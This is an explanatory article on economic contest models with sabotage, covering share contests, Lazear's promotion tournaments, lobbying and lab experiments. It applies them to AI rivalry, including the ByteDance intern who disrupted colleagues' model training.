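# Contest models with sabotage and their application to AI rivalry

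## What a contest with sabotage is

Contest theory is a branch of economics that studies competitions in which every competitor uses resources it cannot get back, win or lose. Economists call these competitions contests. Examples include elections, lawsuits, wars, patent races, lobbying for a government licence and promotion inside a firm. An ordinary auction is not a contest, because the losing bidders keep their money. Since the 1980s, a smaller body of work has studied contests in which competitors can also use resources to damage one another, mostly in office promotions and sport. The same models now appear in discussions of AI, where companies and governments race for a lead and each could try to slow the others down.

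Suppose two builders want the same contract to renovate a school. Each pays an architect for drawings and spends a few weekends estimating the price of the job. The loser will have paid for drawings that nobody will use. What each builder spends on its own bid is productive effort, meaning resources a competitor spends to raise its own output (here, the quality of the bid). One of them could also call the school and cast doubt on the other's past work. This is sabotage, a deliberate act that lowers a rival's output or chance of winning but takes resources or carries risk for the saboteur. The call takes time, might bring a lawsuit and does nothing to improve the caller's own bid. But because the school has to choose one of the two builders, any reduction in one's chance of winning raises the other's by the same amount.

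Early writers on labour used "sabotage" for workers slowing down on purpose when wages were low. *Pay Equality and Industrial Politics* (Lazear, 1989) gave economists the modern sense, any costly action by which one worker lowers another's output, and *Sabotage in Contests* (Chowdhury and Gürtler, 2015) extends it to contests in general. Its examples include John H. Patterson, the owner of the National Cash Register Company, who in the 1890s employed salesmen to follow his competitors' salesmen from shop to shop and persuade customers to cancel their orders. Another is male satin bowerbirds, which wreck the decorated nests that females use to judge rival males.

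### How a contest picks its winner

A contest model needs a rule, called the contest success function, that turns everyone's output into each competitor's chance of winning. Chowdhury, Kovenock and Mukherjee (2024), in *Experimental Research on Contests*, count three such functions in wide use. The simplest is an auction in which everyone pays their bid and the highest bidder always wins. Most models of sabotage use one of the other two, the share form or the rank-order tournament.

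In the share form, which the economist Gordon Tullock introduced in 1980 to study lobbying, a competitor's chance of winning is its output divided by everyone's total output, as in a raffle where each unit of output is one ticket. If one side produces 30 and the other 10, the first wins with probability 30/40, or 75%. Producing more raises a competitor's chance but can't guarantee a win while a rival produces anything. Modellers can adjust the role of luck by raising every output to some power before dividing. With a power of zero, all competitors have the same chance whatever their output, and as the power grows the contest approaches the auction.

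Edward Lazear and Sherwin Rosen proposed the rank-order tournament in 1981 as a model of pay inside firms. Each competitor's output is its effort plus a random term, which stands for luck or measurement error, and the highest output wins. The chance of winning therefore depends on the difference between two competitors' efforts, whereas in the share form it depends on their ratio. In a tournament, efforts of 30 against 10 give the leader the same chance of winning as efforts of 120 against 100. In the share form, the leader's chance is 75% in the first case and about 55% in the second.

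The two forms are more closely related than this suggests. Amegashie (2013), in *Sabotage in Contests*, notes that a tournament reduces to the share form if luck multiplies effort instead of adding to it and follows an exponential distribution. Modellers therefore often pick whichever form is easier to solve.

### A share contest worked through

Take two competitors, A and B, a prize worth 100, and a cost of 1 for each unit of output. A spends x and B spends y. A's expected payoff is its chance of winning times the prize, less what it spent:

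100 × x/(x + y) − x

One more unit of spending raises A's expected winnings by 100y/(x + y)². A should keep spending until that gain falls to 1, the price of the unit. Solving for x gives A's best reply when B spends y, x = 10√y − y.

| B spends | A's best reply | A's chance of winning | A's expected payoff |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 9 | 90% | 81 |
| 4 | 16 | 80% | 64 |
| 16 | 24 | 60% | 36 |
| 25 | 25 | 50% | 25 |
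| 49 | 21 | 30% | 9 |
| 81 | 9 | 10% | 1 |

As B spends more, A's best reply is at first to spend more too, and then to spend less. B's best replies to A follow the same pattern, so each competitor's spending is a best reply to the other's only when both spend 25. This is the Nash equilibrium, a set of choices from which no competitor gains by changing its own choice alone. If B spends 25, A's expected payoff is 25 from spending 25, but only about 24.5 from spending 30 and 24.4 from spending 20. Chowdhury and Sheremeta (2014), in *Strategically equivalent contests*, give the general result for two competitors who are indifferent to risk: each spends a quarter of the prize.

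The two contestants together spend half the prize, yet their odds are even, as they would be if both spent almost nothing. If they agreed to spend 1 each, each would have an expected net gain of 49. The agreement would not hold without enforcement, since either could spend 9 while the other spent 1 and expect a net gain of 81.

Chowdhury and colleagues report that subjects in laboratory experiments on share-form contests tend to spend more than the equilibrium predicts, and that individual spending also varies more than it predicts. Proposed explanations range from simple mistakes to the pleasure of winning. Subjects do not reliably overspend in rank-order tournaments. In a share contest, then, real spending is more likely to be above the predicted quarter of the prize than below it.

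### Adding sabotage to the payoff

Chowdhury and Gürtler write the payoff for a contest with any number of competitors. Without sabotage, a competitor expects

w₂ + p(e) × Δw − c(e)

Here w₂ is what a loser receives and Δw is the prize spread, the difference between what the winner and the loser receive. The chance of winning, p, depends on everyone's efforts e, and c is the cost of the competitor's own effort. With sabotage the expression becomes

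w₂ + p(e, s) × Δw − c(e, s)

The new term s is how much each competitor sabotages each of the others. With five competitors, each one now makes five decisions, one about its own effort and four about how much to sabotage each rival. Its chance of winning rises with the sabotage it commits and falls with the sabotage it suffers. The cost c includes carrying out the sabotage, hiding it, and any punishment if somebody finds out.

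Chowdhury and Gürtler credit Ronald Dye (1984) and Lazear (1989) with first adding sabotage to the theory of contests. Lazear has the stronger claim. The abstract of Dye's paper, *The Trouble with Tournaments*, lists four problems with paying people by rank, including collusion to work less and the difficulty of comparing different kinds of output, but sabotage is not among them. Amegashie calls Lazear's paper the seminal one.

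A rational competitor will sabotage a rival until the cost of a little more damage equals its benefit, which is the increase in the chance of winning multiplied by the prize spread. In the share contest above, with both sides at 25, suppose A can destroy 5 units of B's output. A's chance of winning rises from 50% to 25/45, about 55.6%, so the sabotage is worth up to 5.6 to A if B does not respond. But B can do the same. If both do, each has 20 units left, the odds are even again, and both have paid for the sabotage on top of the original 25.

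Amegashie applies the same idea to a rank-order tournament, and his result can be illustrated with numbers. Suppose the prize spread is 100 and, when the two competitors are level, one more unit of effort raises the chance of winning by one percentage point, so that unit is worth 1. If the cost of effort is the square of the effort divided by 50, an extra unit costs 1 once a competitor has reached 25, and without sabotage each competitor stops there. Now suppose competitors can also sabotage each other, that each unit of sabotage removes one unit of the rival's output, and that cost depends in the same way on effort and sabotage combined. A unit of either changes the gap between the competitors by the same amount, so the equilibrium fixes only their total, at 25 for each competitor. If each puts 10 of that into sabotage, each produces 15, loses 10 to the other's sabotage and ends with 5.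 Their costs and chances of winning are the same as without sabotage, but their combined output falls from 50 to 10.

Amegashie concludes that sabotage crowds out productive effort. In this version, the conclusion follows almost directly from the assumption that the two cost the same and count the same, and the model does not determine how the 25 divides between them. In richer models the split depends on what each costs and on how many rivals there are, which research on lobbying contests has worked out in some detail. Some economists instead model sabotage as raising the rival's cost of effort, or lowering the prize's value to the rival, rather than as reducing the rival's finished output directly.

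### Punishment, spite and cheating

Chowdhury and Gürtler use motive to distinguish sabotage from other acts that hurt a competitor. A saboteur damages someone else to gain materially, through a better chance of winning the prize. People usually punish because someone has broken a norm or behaved unfairly, and they often expect nothing in return. Spite doesn't require material gain either. Experimenters have studied it in games where subjects can pay to burn other people's money.

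Sabotage is hard to distinguish from punishment when the punisher also writes the rules. Burma's military rulers presented their detention of Aung San Suu Kyi, whose party won 59% of the vote in the 1990 election, as punishment. Chowdhury and Gürtler class the detention as sabotage of a political rival. Outsiders can't easily observe motive, and a government that attacks another's weapons programme can generally cite a norm to justify it.

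Cheating overlaps with sabotage. An athlete who takes a banned drug cheats by distorting his own performance, without reducing anyone else's output. A footballer who fouls an opponent damages a rival. According to one much-repeated claim, the boxer Sonny Liston fought Muhammad Ali with a substance on his gloves that stung Ali's eyes, which would be both cheating and sabotage. Sabotage can also be legal, and negative advertising is the usual example. When the soup maker Progresso ran advertisements about the monosodium glutamate in Campbell's soups, Campbell's US soup sales fell by 4% to 5%.

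### What the research had found by 2015

Chowdhury and Gürtler's survey finds that theory and evidence agree on several points. Competitors sabotage more when the prize is larger and less when the cost of sabotage is higher. They usually target the ablest rival, who is the biggest threat to everyone else. Besides destroying output, sabotage discourages competitors who expect it from putting in effort, and the most talented may not enter at all. Some policies meant to help can backfire, since handicaps that even up the field seem to provoke more sabotage, as does telling competitors how they rank. An organiser can reduce sabotage by raising its cost, keeping abilities and interim results secret, or admitting more competitors, since damage to one rival then benefits many others besides the saboteur. Narrowing the prize spread also helps, but it reduces productive effort. Where effort is itself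 wasteful, as in much lobbying, some sabotage may even benefit society by discouraging people from competing. Nearly all the evidence comes from laboratories and sports, because people who sabotage colleagues or competitors seldom leave records. The evidence for the direction of these effects is decent, but their size outside those settings was largely unknown when the survey appeared.

Later models change some of the assumptions. *Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* finds that a winner-take-all prize often leads competitors to sabotage one another until their chances of winning are equal, whereas several prizes lead them to target weaker opponents, which makes the best competitors more likely to finish first. *Sabotage and Free Riding in Contests with a Group-Specific Public-Good/Bad Prize* (2025) models contests between groups, where some members may work against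 their own side and a group's net effort can fall below zero.

### Why AI rivalry invites these models

Rivalry over AI has the main features of a contest with sabotage. Companies compete for customers, researchers and capital, while states, chiefly the United States and China, compete for economic and military advantage. The money spent is gone whoever wins, since a company cannot recover what it spent training a system that a competitor then overtakes. Many of those involved also think that most of the prize will go to whoever first builds superintelligence, meaning AI that far exceeds humans at nearly all cognitive tasks. Even if they are wrong, competitors who expect a huge prize spread will act on that belief, and theory predicts the most sabotage when the prize spread is huge. AI projects also offer many targets, including data centres, power supplies, chip deliveries, software and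 staff.

There is formal support for treating a technology race this way. Michael Baye and Heidrun Hoppe, whose work Chowdhury and Sheremeta cite, identified conditions under which patent-race models are equivalent to Tullock's share contest, so results for one apply to the other.

Some assumptions fit AI rivalry less well. The models in Chowdhury and Gürtler's survey all fix the total probability of winning, so whatever one competitor loses the others gain, but the survey gives patent races as a case where this can fail. The size of the prize is usually fixed too, although *The theory of contests* allows it to depend on what the competitors do, which seems the better starting point if a reckless race could spoil the prize for everyone. Defence against sabotage had received almost no study by 2015, but it is relevant to AI rivalry because data centres have guards.

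Most of the remedies in the survey assume an organiser, such as an employer or a sports federation, that can change the prizes and punish offenders. Companies at least answer to courts and regulators. States at war have no organiser, as Chowdhury and Gürtler note, and states racing to build AI have very little like one. Under the proposal known as Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, or MAIM, these states would deter one another's bids for AI dominance by threatening to sabotage those bids.

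## Promotion contests in firms: pay gaps and sabotage among colleagues

Steve Ballmer, who ran Microsoft from 2000, introduced a review system in which managers ranked employees against one another. People at the top received bonuses and promotions, and people at the bottom often had reason to fear for their jobs. One engineer reported that colleagues "will openly sabotage other people's efforts", though more often people withheld information that might have helped someone else up the ranking. Chowdhury and Gürtler offer this story only as an anecdote, but it fairly illustrates what economists mean by sabotage at work.

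Employers like promotions as an incentive partly because a manager only has to judge who did better, which is easier than measuring how much each person produced. But when pay depends on comparisons between colleagues, a pay gap also rewards anyone who makes a colleague look worse. Lazear's 1989 paper uses this to explain why a firm might want wage compression, meaning pay differences smaller than the differences in what people contribute. Wage compression would be hard to explain if effort were the only way to win. Personnel managers often defend it on the ground that it prevents disharmony, but Lazear thought this argument hasty, since good workers may resent being paid like everyone else.

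### Lazear's model step by step

In a rank-order tournament model, two workers, A and B, compete for one promotion. The winner earns W₁ and the loser W₂. Each worker chooses effort e and sabotage s, and the sabotage is subtracted from the other worker's output.

A's lead over B, leaving luck aside, is therefore

(e_A − s_B) − (e_B − s_A) = (e_A + s_A) − (e_B + s_B)

Effort and sabotage count equally towards the lead, as in the earlier tournament example.

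Let g be the amount by which an extra unit of lead raises a worker's chance of winning when the two workers are level. If luck decides most promotions, g is small. The extra unit is worth x = g × (W₁ − W₂), the prize spread weighted for luck.

The last piece is cost. Suppose each worker bears a cost of

e²/2 + k × s²/2

where k says how much dearer sabotage is than effort, pangs of conscience included. Tachibanaki and Takeuchi (2004), in *Treatment of Hawks and Doves*, use costs of this kind in their version of Lazear's model. One more unit of effort costs e, so a worker keeps adding effort until e = x. One more unit of sabotage costs k × s, so a worker keeps adding sabotage until s = x/k.

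Effort and sabotage both rise in proportion to x. If the firm doubles the raise that comes with promotion, it gets twice as much of each, so any spread that produces effort also produces sabotage.

Noisy evaluations don't help much either. More luck lowers g, which discourages sabotage but discourages effort equally. If the firm makes up for this with a bigger raise, x and sabotage both return to their previous levels.

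### Why the firm narrows the gap

What the firm has left from each worker is effort minus sabotage, or x(1 − 1/k). Lazear's firms have to compete for staff, which pushes total wages up to total output, so the firm that attracts workers is the one whose pay structure leaves them best off after the cost of their exertions. It picks the x that makes output minus cost as large as possible:

x(1 − 1/k) − (x²/2)(1 + 1/k)

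A little more x adds 1 − 1/k to output and x(1 + 1/k) to cost. The two are equal at

x = (k − 1)/(k + 1)

If sabotage is impossible, the best x is 1. If sabotage is three times as costly as effort, the best x is 2/4, so the firm should halve the spread. The table shows this case, with every quantity except x multiplied by 60 to keep the numbers simple.

| x | Effort | Sabotage | Output left | Worker's cost | Output minus cost |
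|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 15 | 5 | 10 | 2.5 | 7.5 |
| 0.5 | 30 | 10 | 20 | 10 | 10 |
| 0.75 | 45 | 15 | 30 | 22.5 | 7.5 |
| 1 | 60 | 20 | 40 | 40 | 0 |
| 1, sabotage impossible | 60 | 0 | 60 | 30 | 30 |

A firm that ignores sabotage and sets x at 1 still gets 40 units of output from each worker, twice what it gets at the best spread. But the workers' costs equal all of that output, and the firm has to cover those costs in wages or lose its staff. So in this example narrowing the pay gap never raises output, but it does reduce exertion that mostly cancels out. Amegashie, summarising Lazear, says narrower gaps may raise output where destructive behaviour is bad enough, though this is not guaranteed.

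At k = 1, effort and sabotage cancel and the firm gains nothing from a spread of any size. Below 1, each worker destroys more than they make, so any spread does harm and the firm should drop the contest and reward people some other way. Raising k from 3 to 9, say through better supervision, lifts the best x from 0.5 to 0.8 and output minus cost from 10 to about 21. A firm that catches more sabotage can therefore benefit from larger pay gaps.

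Effort and sabotage are proportional because of the quadratic costs, and this does not hold in some other models. In Amegashie's 2012 model of a two-stage contest, competitors use no sabotage while the prize is below a threshold. Above the threshold, effort stops growing and further increases in the prize only increase sabotage. In a 2003 model by Kong-Pin Chen, sabotage does not depend on the prize, which Amegashie attributes to a linear assumption. If Amegashie's threshold model is right, a firm could widen pay gaps for years without causing sabotage, and then find that the next increase adds sabotage but no effort.

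### Hawks, doves and keeping rivals apart

People differ in how readily they would harm a colleague. Lazear calls the aggressive ones hawks and the peaceful ones doves, and he recommends that firms take these differences into account.

Tachibanaki and Takeuchi put hawks and doves in the same workplace. Sabotage is easier for hawks, and effort is easier for doves to the same degree. Suppose each worker's easier activity has half the cost of the harder one, and x is 1. The hawk then puts in 1 unit of effort and 2 of sabotage, and the dove does the reverse. Each worker's output is their own effort minus the other's sabotage, which is 1 − 1 = 0 for the hawk and 2 − 2 = 0 for the dove. The hawk wins the promotion half the time.

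Separating hawks from doves helps only if the firm then pays the two groups differently. At the same spread, two doves paired with each other produce 1 each and two hawks paired with each other produce −1 each, so the four workers' total output is zero however the firm arranges them. Once they are separated, the firm can give the hawks flat pay, which removes their reason for sabotage, and offer the doves a modest promotion ladder. With these numbers, the best x for the doves is 1/3, at which each produces 1/3 at a cost of 1/6.

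A hawk would rather work among doves, because he would win as often as they do and earn wages that their output was meant to pay for. So a firm can't count on applicants to sort themselves honestly, and has to judge character when it hires.

Lazear also argues that if people rise by beating colleagues, hawks will fill the upper ranks, and a contest among senior managers will then be a contest among the people most inclined to sabotage. This requires hawks to sabotage more easily than doves and work just as easily, so the mirror-image hawk described above has no advantage. Lazear suggests paying senior managers for their own output instead, which gives them no reason to spoil anyone else's work.

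A firm can also keep competitors physically apart. Lazear gives the example of the telephone company AT&T, which before its break-up usually chose its president from the heads of its subsidiaries rather than from head office, where rivals worked side by side and sabotage seemed more common. Hiring from outside has a similar effect, because a candidate who has not yet joined is hard to sabotage. The sabotage argument leaves out that both policies give people at head office less reason to work for the top job, since they know it will go to someone from elsewhere. AT&T's practice also has an obvious explanation unrelated to sabotage, which is that running a subsidiary is good preparation for running the company.

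### Dividing the prizes differently

So far, the firm has chosen only the size of the pay gap. With three or more competitors, it can also choose which ranks the pay gaps fall between.

*Selection Efficiency in Multiple-Prize Tournaments with Sabotage* models three workers with different abilities and three wages. An extra unit of effort improves a worker's position against both rivals, while a unit of sabotage sets back only one. One unit of effort raises the chance of finishing first by as much as sabotaging both rivals by one unit each. When the only pay gap is between first and second place, workers target the stronger rival. When it is between second and last, they target the weaker one, since they only need someone else to come last. This change of target is why several prizes help the best competitor finish first.

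Unlike compression, spreading the prizes redirects sabotage toward the weakest member of the group. In this model, abler workers both work harder and sabotage more, so the weakest faces the colleagues best equipped to do damage. A firm might accept this if it mainly wants to pick the right manager, but probably shouldn't if it needs all three people to stay productive. The proofs need particular assumptions about how luck is distributed and how steeply costs rise, and the results have not yet been tested against data.

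*Equal Pay for Unequal Work* (Bose, Pal and Sappington, 2010) explains equal pay in a model without promotion. The owner of a team has not yet fixed how to reward its members, and each member can gain by spoiling teammates' work so that the owner chooses a scheme that favors the saboteur. If the owner commits in advance to paying everyone the same, despite differences in ability and contribution, this reason for sabotage disappears. The owner gains, and under plausible conditions some others also gain and nobody loses. If the owner merely tended to pay people equally, without committing to it, members would still have a reason to sabotage each other.

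### What surveys and experiments have found

Office sabotage leaves few records, so the workplace evidence is mostly indirect. Robert Drago and Gerald Garvey published the best-known study, a survey of Australian employees, in 1998. Amegashie reports that the workers surveyed were less willing to help their colleagues where the gains from promotion were high. Chowdhury and Gürtler report the same pattern for pay that depends on relative performance. They take the finding as evidence that sabotage matters in practice, since help raises a colleague's output and sabotage lowers it.

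That is a reasonable reading of Microsoft-style information hoarding, but a weaker basis for conclusions about more harmful acts. Declining to help a colleague saves time and almost never breaks a rule, whereas sabotage in the contest models requires the saboteur to give something up. A survey taken at one time also can't separate the effect of the pay scheme from the effects of the people and jobs that go with it. Firms that offer big promotions may attract hawks or have jobs in which there is less to help with.

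Tachibanaki and Takeuchi tried to test pay compression directly, with questionnaires from 1,861 white-collar employees of large Japanese firms in five industries. They classified employees as hawks or doves by their answers to six questions, such as whether cooperation matters and whether they expected to rise high in the firm. They then compared the share of hawks in each industry with the spread of wages. Among employees aged 30 to 39, industries with more hawks had more equal pay (a correlation of −0.51), as Lazear's theory implies. Among those aged 40 to 49, industries with more hawks had less equal pay (+0.71). They conclude that large Japanese firms compress young employees' pay to limit sabotage.

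Five industries are far too few to support that conclusion. With five data points, a correlation must be about 0.88 in size to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level, and none of theirs is. They also did not measure sabotage. They found that better-paid people are more hawkish and suggest this may show that hawks win promotions. But the questionnaire itself could have produced this result, since well-paid people have better grounds for expecting to rise.

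Laboratory experiments get around the missing records because the experimenter can observe every choice. Christine Harbring and Bernd Irlenbusch ran rank-order tournaments with groups of four, in which each participant chose how much effort to supply and how much to sabotage the others. In their 2005 study, effort and sabotage both rose with the winner's prize. Sabotage was also higher when a participant in the employer's role had chosen the prizes than when the experimenters had fixed them. If the prizes were comparable, this is hard to reconcile with Lazear's model, in which the same prize spread should produce the same sabotage whoever set it. Resentment of the employer would explain the difference.

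Their 2011 study confirmed that sabotage grows with the prize spread. Sabotage fell when the principal and the workers could communicate and agree on small spreads in return for high output, which is Lazear's compression reached by negotiation. It also fell when the instructions described the task as an employment relationship and called the destructive option "sabotage". Amegashie says that Harbring and Irlenbusch accordingly advise firms to use morally loaded words for it in codes of conduct. If a change of wording matters, then k depends partly on conscience, and a firm can raise it cheaply. Sabotage also grew with the spread in other experiments that Amegashie reviews, and in several of them the people who set the prizes responded by narrowing the spread.

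These experiments can't show how large the effect is in a firm, because the experimenter sets the cost of sabotage, k. They show how people respond to a pay gap at the chosen k, but they don't measure k in an actual office. A firm needs to know k to decide how far to compress pay, or whether to compress it at all.

In 2010, Jeffrey Carpenter, Peter Matthews and John Schirm ran an experiment that was closer to office work. Participants did a real clerical task, whose output the experimenters measured by quantity and quality, and then privately rated one another's work on both counts, much as employees do in peer review. They could sabotage a rival by marking them down, at no cost to themselves. The most useful finding was that people who expected harsh ratings from their competitors worked less in the first place, so sabotage reduced effort as well as distorting information about who deserved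 to win. The experiment may exaggerate how much sabotage a real review system would produce, because it leaves out long-term restraints such as having to work with the same colleagues next month. A later experiment by Gary Charness and colleagues found that the chance to sabotage seriously harmed performance even in contests for status.

Another possible explanation for compressed pay, which doesn't involve sabotage, is that unequal pay lowers morale. *The Morale Effects of Pay Inequality* tested this over a month with Indian manufacturing workers. Some production units paid everyone the same flat daily wage, while others paid more to workers who had ranked higher for productivity at the start. Where workers could not easily see how productive their colleagues were, unequal pay cut output by 0.45 standard deviations and attendance by 18 percentage points. It also made workers less able to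 cooperate when doing so was in their own interests. Where workers could plainly see that a better-paid colleague was more productive, unequal pay had no discernible effect.

The wages were flat, so workers had nothing to gain by lowering a colleague's output, and Lazear's mechanism was not at work. It is therefore hard to take a firm's compressed pay as evidence that it fears sabotage, since it may be protecting morale instead. Making everyone's output visible should cure a morale problem, but it could make sabotage worse by showing workers whom to attack.

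### The ByteDance intern

In August 2024 ByteDance, the Chinese company that owns TikTok, dismissed an intern for interfering with the training of AI models. The case became public that October. The headline of Rogelberg (2024), *The company that owns TikTok just fired an intern who ‘maliciously interfered’*, included a figure of $10 million in damage. According to NDTV's *TikTok Maker Bytedance Sues Intern For AI Breach, Seeks 9 Crore*, ByteDance called the rumours, which also included a figure of more than 8,000 graphics processors, "seriously exaggerated".

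The intern, Tian Keyu, had been with ByteDance since 2021 and worked in the team that builds technology for its commercial products. 申妈的朋友圈's *被字节开除的实习生、北大博士田柯宇，在世界模型领域创业* (2026) describes an internal notice of 5 November 2024 that accused him of writing and altering code in June and July to attack the training of a team research project, because he was unhappy with how the team allocated its resources. Later in November, ByteDance sued him for 8 million yuan (about $1.1 million) and a public apology. TechNode's *ByteDance sues former intern for alleged code tampering* (2024) reported the company's claim that the interference had not affected official projects or other business.

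字母榜's *田柯宇“投毒”疑云* (2026) reports Tian's own account, given on a podcast in October 2026, that another intern had been stopping colleagues' programs and taking over their computing capacity. He said colleagues complained to the team's leader and nothing changed. Tian says he was not a victim and was not short of capacity himself. He had a chatbot write a program that stalled or stopped the other intern's jobs, so that the surplus capacity would go back to everyone else. He called this answering violence with violence and admitted that it was wrong.

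Tian describes about five occasions of interference in ten days, but a document by former colleagues who were involved says that it affected two projects over four months. One was a strategically important video generator, and the other was an interns' research project that used around a hundred processors. 凤凰网科技's *被字节开除实习生田柯宇创业估值2亿美元 投毒事件双方说法分歧* (2026) examined the document and found that two of the three named witnesses were joint first authors on the video project. This makes the document more likely to be authentic, but it also makes those two witnesses parties to the dispute.

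Whether this counts as sabotage in Lazear's sense depends on the motive, which the two sides dispute. If the company is right, the prize was computing capacity, and a worker who kills a rival's training run gains twice, since the rival falls behind and the processors come free. On Tian's account, he was punishing someone who had broken a norm, which Chowdhury and Gürtler would class separately. Nobody outside can settle this from what is public, and Tian has an obvious interest in the version that flatters him. But even his version describes a team that behaved as the models predict. He says that one colleague had submitted nothing by the end of a working day, because the other intern would only shut it down. Carpenter and his co-researchers measured the same loss of effort.

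Sabotage in that team evidently took little effort, since Tian already had access to the systems and a chatbot wrote the code. The remaining deterrent was the penalty, which was milder than the lawsuit suggested. The court found a breach of contract and ordered him to pay 500,000 yuan, a sixteenth of what ByteDance had asked for, and to forfeit all his wages, according to IT之家's *挑战李飞飞* (2026), which relays a Bloomberg report. By then investors had put nearly $30 million into his new AI company, at a valuation of $200 million. Tian says he accepts the award and that the attention has been good for business, according to 杨's *字节前实习生田柯宇回应“模型投毒”* (2026). ByteDance's appeal was still under way on 13 October 2026.

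## Lobbying contests: when damaging a rival beats working harder

In Lazear's promotion contest between two workers, a unit of sabotage helps a worker as much as a unit of effort, so the worker's choice between them depends only on their costs. In the share contest, which economists use to study lobbying, the value of sabotage also depends on how strong the saboteur already is and how many others want the prize.

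### Two ways to lobby

Much lobbying is rent-seeking, which means spending resources to capture an existing gain, such as the profits from a monopoly licence, without creating anything new. In *Sabotage in Rent-Seeking Contests* (Konrad, 2000), each lobbyist can spend money on standard rent-seeking, which improves its own case, and on sabotage, which weakens a particular rival's case. Suppose five telephone companies want one licence. Each can commission a study of how many villages its own network would reach, or a study claiming that a named rival's network would keep failing. The first study counts as productive effort in the sense used so far, even if it is useful only to the company.

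If the hostile study works, the ministry trusts the victim less and the other four companies have a better chance, although three of them paid nothing. Konrad calls this the dispersion effect, according to Amegashie's 2013 overview. A company that improves its own bid keeps the whole gain. As the number of bidders grows, the company that pays for the damage gets a smaller share of the benefit, which is why Konrad describes sabotage as a "small number" phenomenon.

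### What a unit of damage is worth

Let p be a competitor's chance of winning a share contest and T the total output of all competitors. If the competitor adds one unit of its own, its chance rises by

(1 − p)/(T + 1)

If it removes one unit from any rival, its chance rises by

p/(T − 1)

In a raffle, for example, someone who holds most of the tickets gains little from buying another but a lot from the removal of someone else's. The reverse is true for someone with few tickets.

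When one unit is small compared with the total, T + 1 and T − 1 are almost the same, so removing one of a rival's units is worth about p/(1 − p) times as much as building one. That ratio is the competitor's odds of winning. If removing a unit costs k times as much as building one, the competitor should spend its next dollar on sabotage when k is below its odds.

If two competitors have outputs of 30 and 10, the leader has a 75% chance of winning. Adding a unit to its own output raises that chance by 0.6 percentage points, while removing one from its rival's raises it by 1.9. For the trailing competitor, adding a unit raises its chance by 1.8 points, and removing one from the leader raises it by only 0.6. If building and sabotage take the same effort per unit, the leader should sabotage and the trailing competitor should build.

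Some research points the other way. In Chaturvedi's 2005 model, as summarised by Chowdhury and Gürtler, the political party with less support sabotages more. The arithmetic above assumes that a unit costs both sides the same. If the weaker side must spend more to win each extra voter, sabotage can be its cheaper option even though each unit of damage benefits it less.

With n equal competitors, each has a chance of 1/n, and the ratio becomes 1/(n − 1).

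| Equal competitors | Value of a unit of damage, compared with a unit built |
|---|---|
| 2 | 1 |
| 3 | 1/2 |
| 5 | 1/4 |
| 10 | 1/9 |

With five competitors, sabotage is the better use of money only if removing a unit of a rival's output costs less than a quarter as much as adding a unit of one's own. This is entirely due to the dispersion effect, in which all of the victim's rivals share the benefit of the damage. Suppose the licence is worth 100 to each of the five telephone companies and a unit of output costs 1, so that each spends 16 in equilibrium. If one company removes a unit of another's output, the victim's chance of winning falls from 20% to about 19%. The other four companies split the lost percentage point equally, so the saboteur gains a quarter of it.

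### The limits of the quarter rule

The quarter applies only to the first unit of damage. Each further unit is worth more because total output has shrunk. If one company destroys all 16 units of one rival's output, its chance of winning rises from 20% to 25%, or 0.31 percentage points per unit destroyed. If it destroys the output of all four rivals, it is certain to win and gains 80 points from 64 units, or 1.25 points per unit. If the price per unit were constant, destroying all four rivals' output would be profitable at any price below 1.25, five times the limit for the first unit alone.

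So the rule is reliable only where each additional bit of damage takes more effort than the last, or where a saboteur can reach only a small part of its rivals' output. Chowdhury and Gürtler likewise derive their condition for the best amount of sabotage only for payoffs with diminishing returns. A smear campaign against a competing lobbyist probably has diminishing returns, since officials stop listening after a while, but a single attack that could end a rival's whole project does not.

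Laboratory evidence supports part of Konrad's result. *Disclosure Policy in Contests with Sabotage and Group Size Uncertainty* (Stäbler, 2024) tested a share contest modelled on Konrad's, in which participants could spend money on raising their own performance or on lowering everyone else's. The experimenter gave more to charity when a group performed better overall, so sabotage had a visible social cost. As theory predicts, participants sabotaged less when they knew the group was larger. But in groups of three, four and five they still sabotaged more than the equilibrium predicts. Stäbler suggests that people may enjoy winning more when they beat more rivals, or may be spiteful. He concludes that sabotage is not necessarily a small number phenomenon, and advises organisers to be cautious about adding competitors to reduce it.

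His experiment is not a clean test of the dispersion effect because Option B damaged every rival at once, leaving no bystander to benefit. Among equal contestants, removing one unit from every rival is worth the same as adding one unit of one's own, however many rivals there are. Harbring and Irlenbusch had already varied the number of competitors in a rank-order tournament in 2008 and found no effect on sabotage, but theory did not predict one in their version of the tournament. Few experiments have tested how the number of competitors affects sabotage, and testing Konrad's claim that bystanders dilute the incentive still requires an experiment in which participants choose a victim.

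Stäbler also found that an organiser can lose less to sabotage by not telling competitors how many of them there are. Each potential participant entered with a fixed probability, so sometimes only one turned up. A lone competitor who knew it was alone did no work, since it was certain to win, but one who did not know still worked, with nobody there to sabotage the result. Concealment raised the group's performance when the chance of being alone was 6% or more, but made no difference when it was 0.4%. Average effort and sabotage were nearly the same under both policies.

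### Damage by percentage

A hostile study might take three supporters away from a lobbyist, which removes a fixed amount of output, or it might make each of the lobbyist's supporters a tenth less confident, which removes a percentage. The ByteDance intern's program was closer to the second case, since it interfered with whatever jobs his colleague was running, and a program that stops half of someone's jobs does more damage the more jobs that person runs.

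In a duel, each side's chance of winning depends only on the ratio between the two outputs, so halving the rival's output has the same effect as doubling one's own, whoever leads. With outputs of 30 and 10, either change raises the leader's chance from 75% to 85.7% and the trailing competitor's from 25% to 40%.

The costs can still differ. The leader would have to build 30 more units to double its output, while the trailing competitor would have to build only 10. If halving the other side's output costs as much as building 20 units, the leader should attack and the trailing competitor should build. But percentage damage is better for the trailing competitor than per-unit damage, because a halving attack destroys 15 units of the leader's output and only 5 of the trailing competitor's.

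Cutting a rival's output by 1% raises a competitor's chance of winning by about p × (1 − p) percentage points, where p is the competitor's current chance. The gain is 0.25 points when the two are level, 0.19 when the competitor has a 75% chance and 0.09 when it has a 90% chance. *Contests with multiplicative sabotage effect*, a theoretical study of duels with proportional damage, fits this pattern. It finds that sabotage can be heavier when the two sides are similarly productive, and that the more productive side does not necessarily suffer more attacks. The proof converts the duel into an ordinary share contest. Damaging the rival and building one's own output are interchangeable in a duel, so each side picks the least costly mix of them, and the cost of that mix replaces the ordinary cost of effort.

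With more than two competitors, the dispersion effect remains even when sabotage does percentage damage. The gain from cutting one rival's output by 1% equals the gain from raising one's own by 1%, multiplied by that rival's share of the rivals' combined output. Among five equal competitors, that share is again one quarter. It is higher for a rival much larger than the others, which is one reason competitors so often attack the front-runner.

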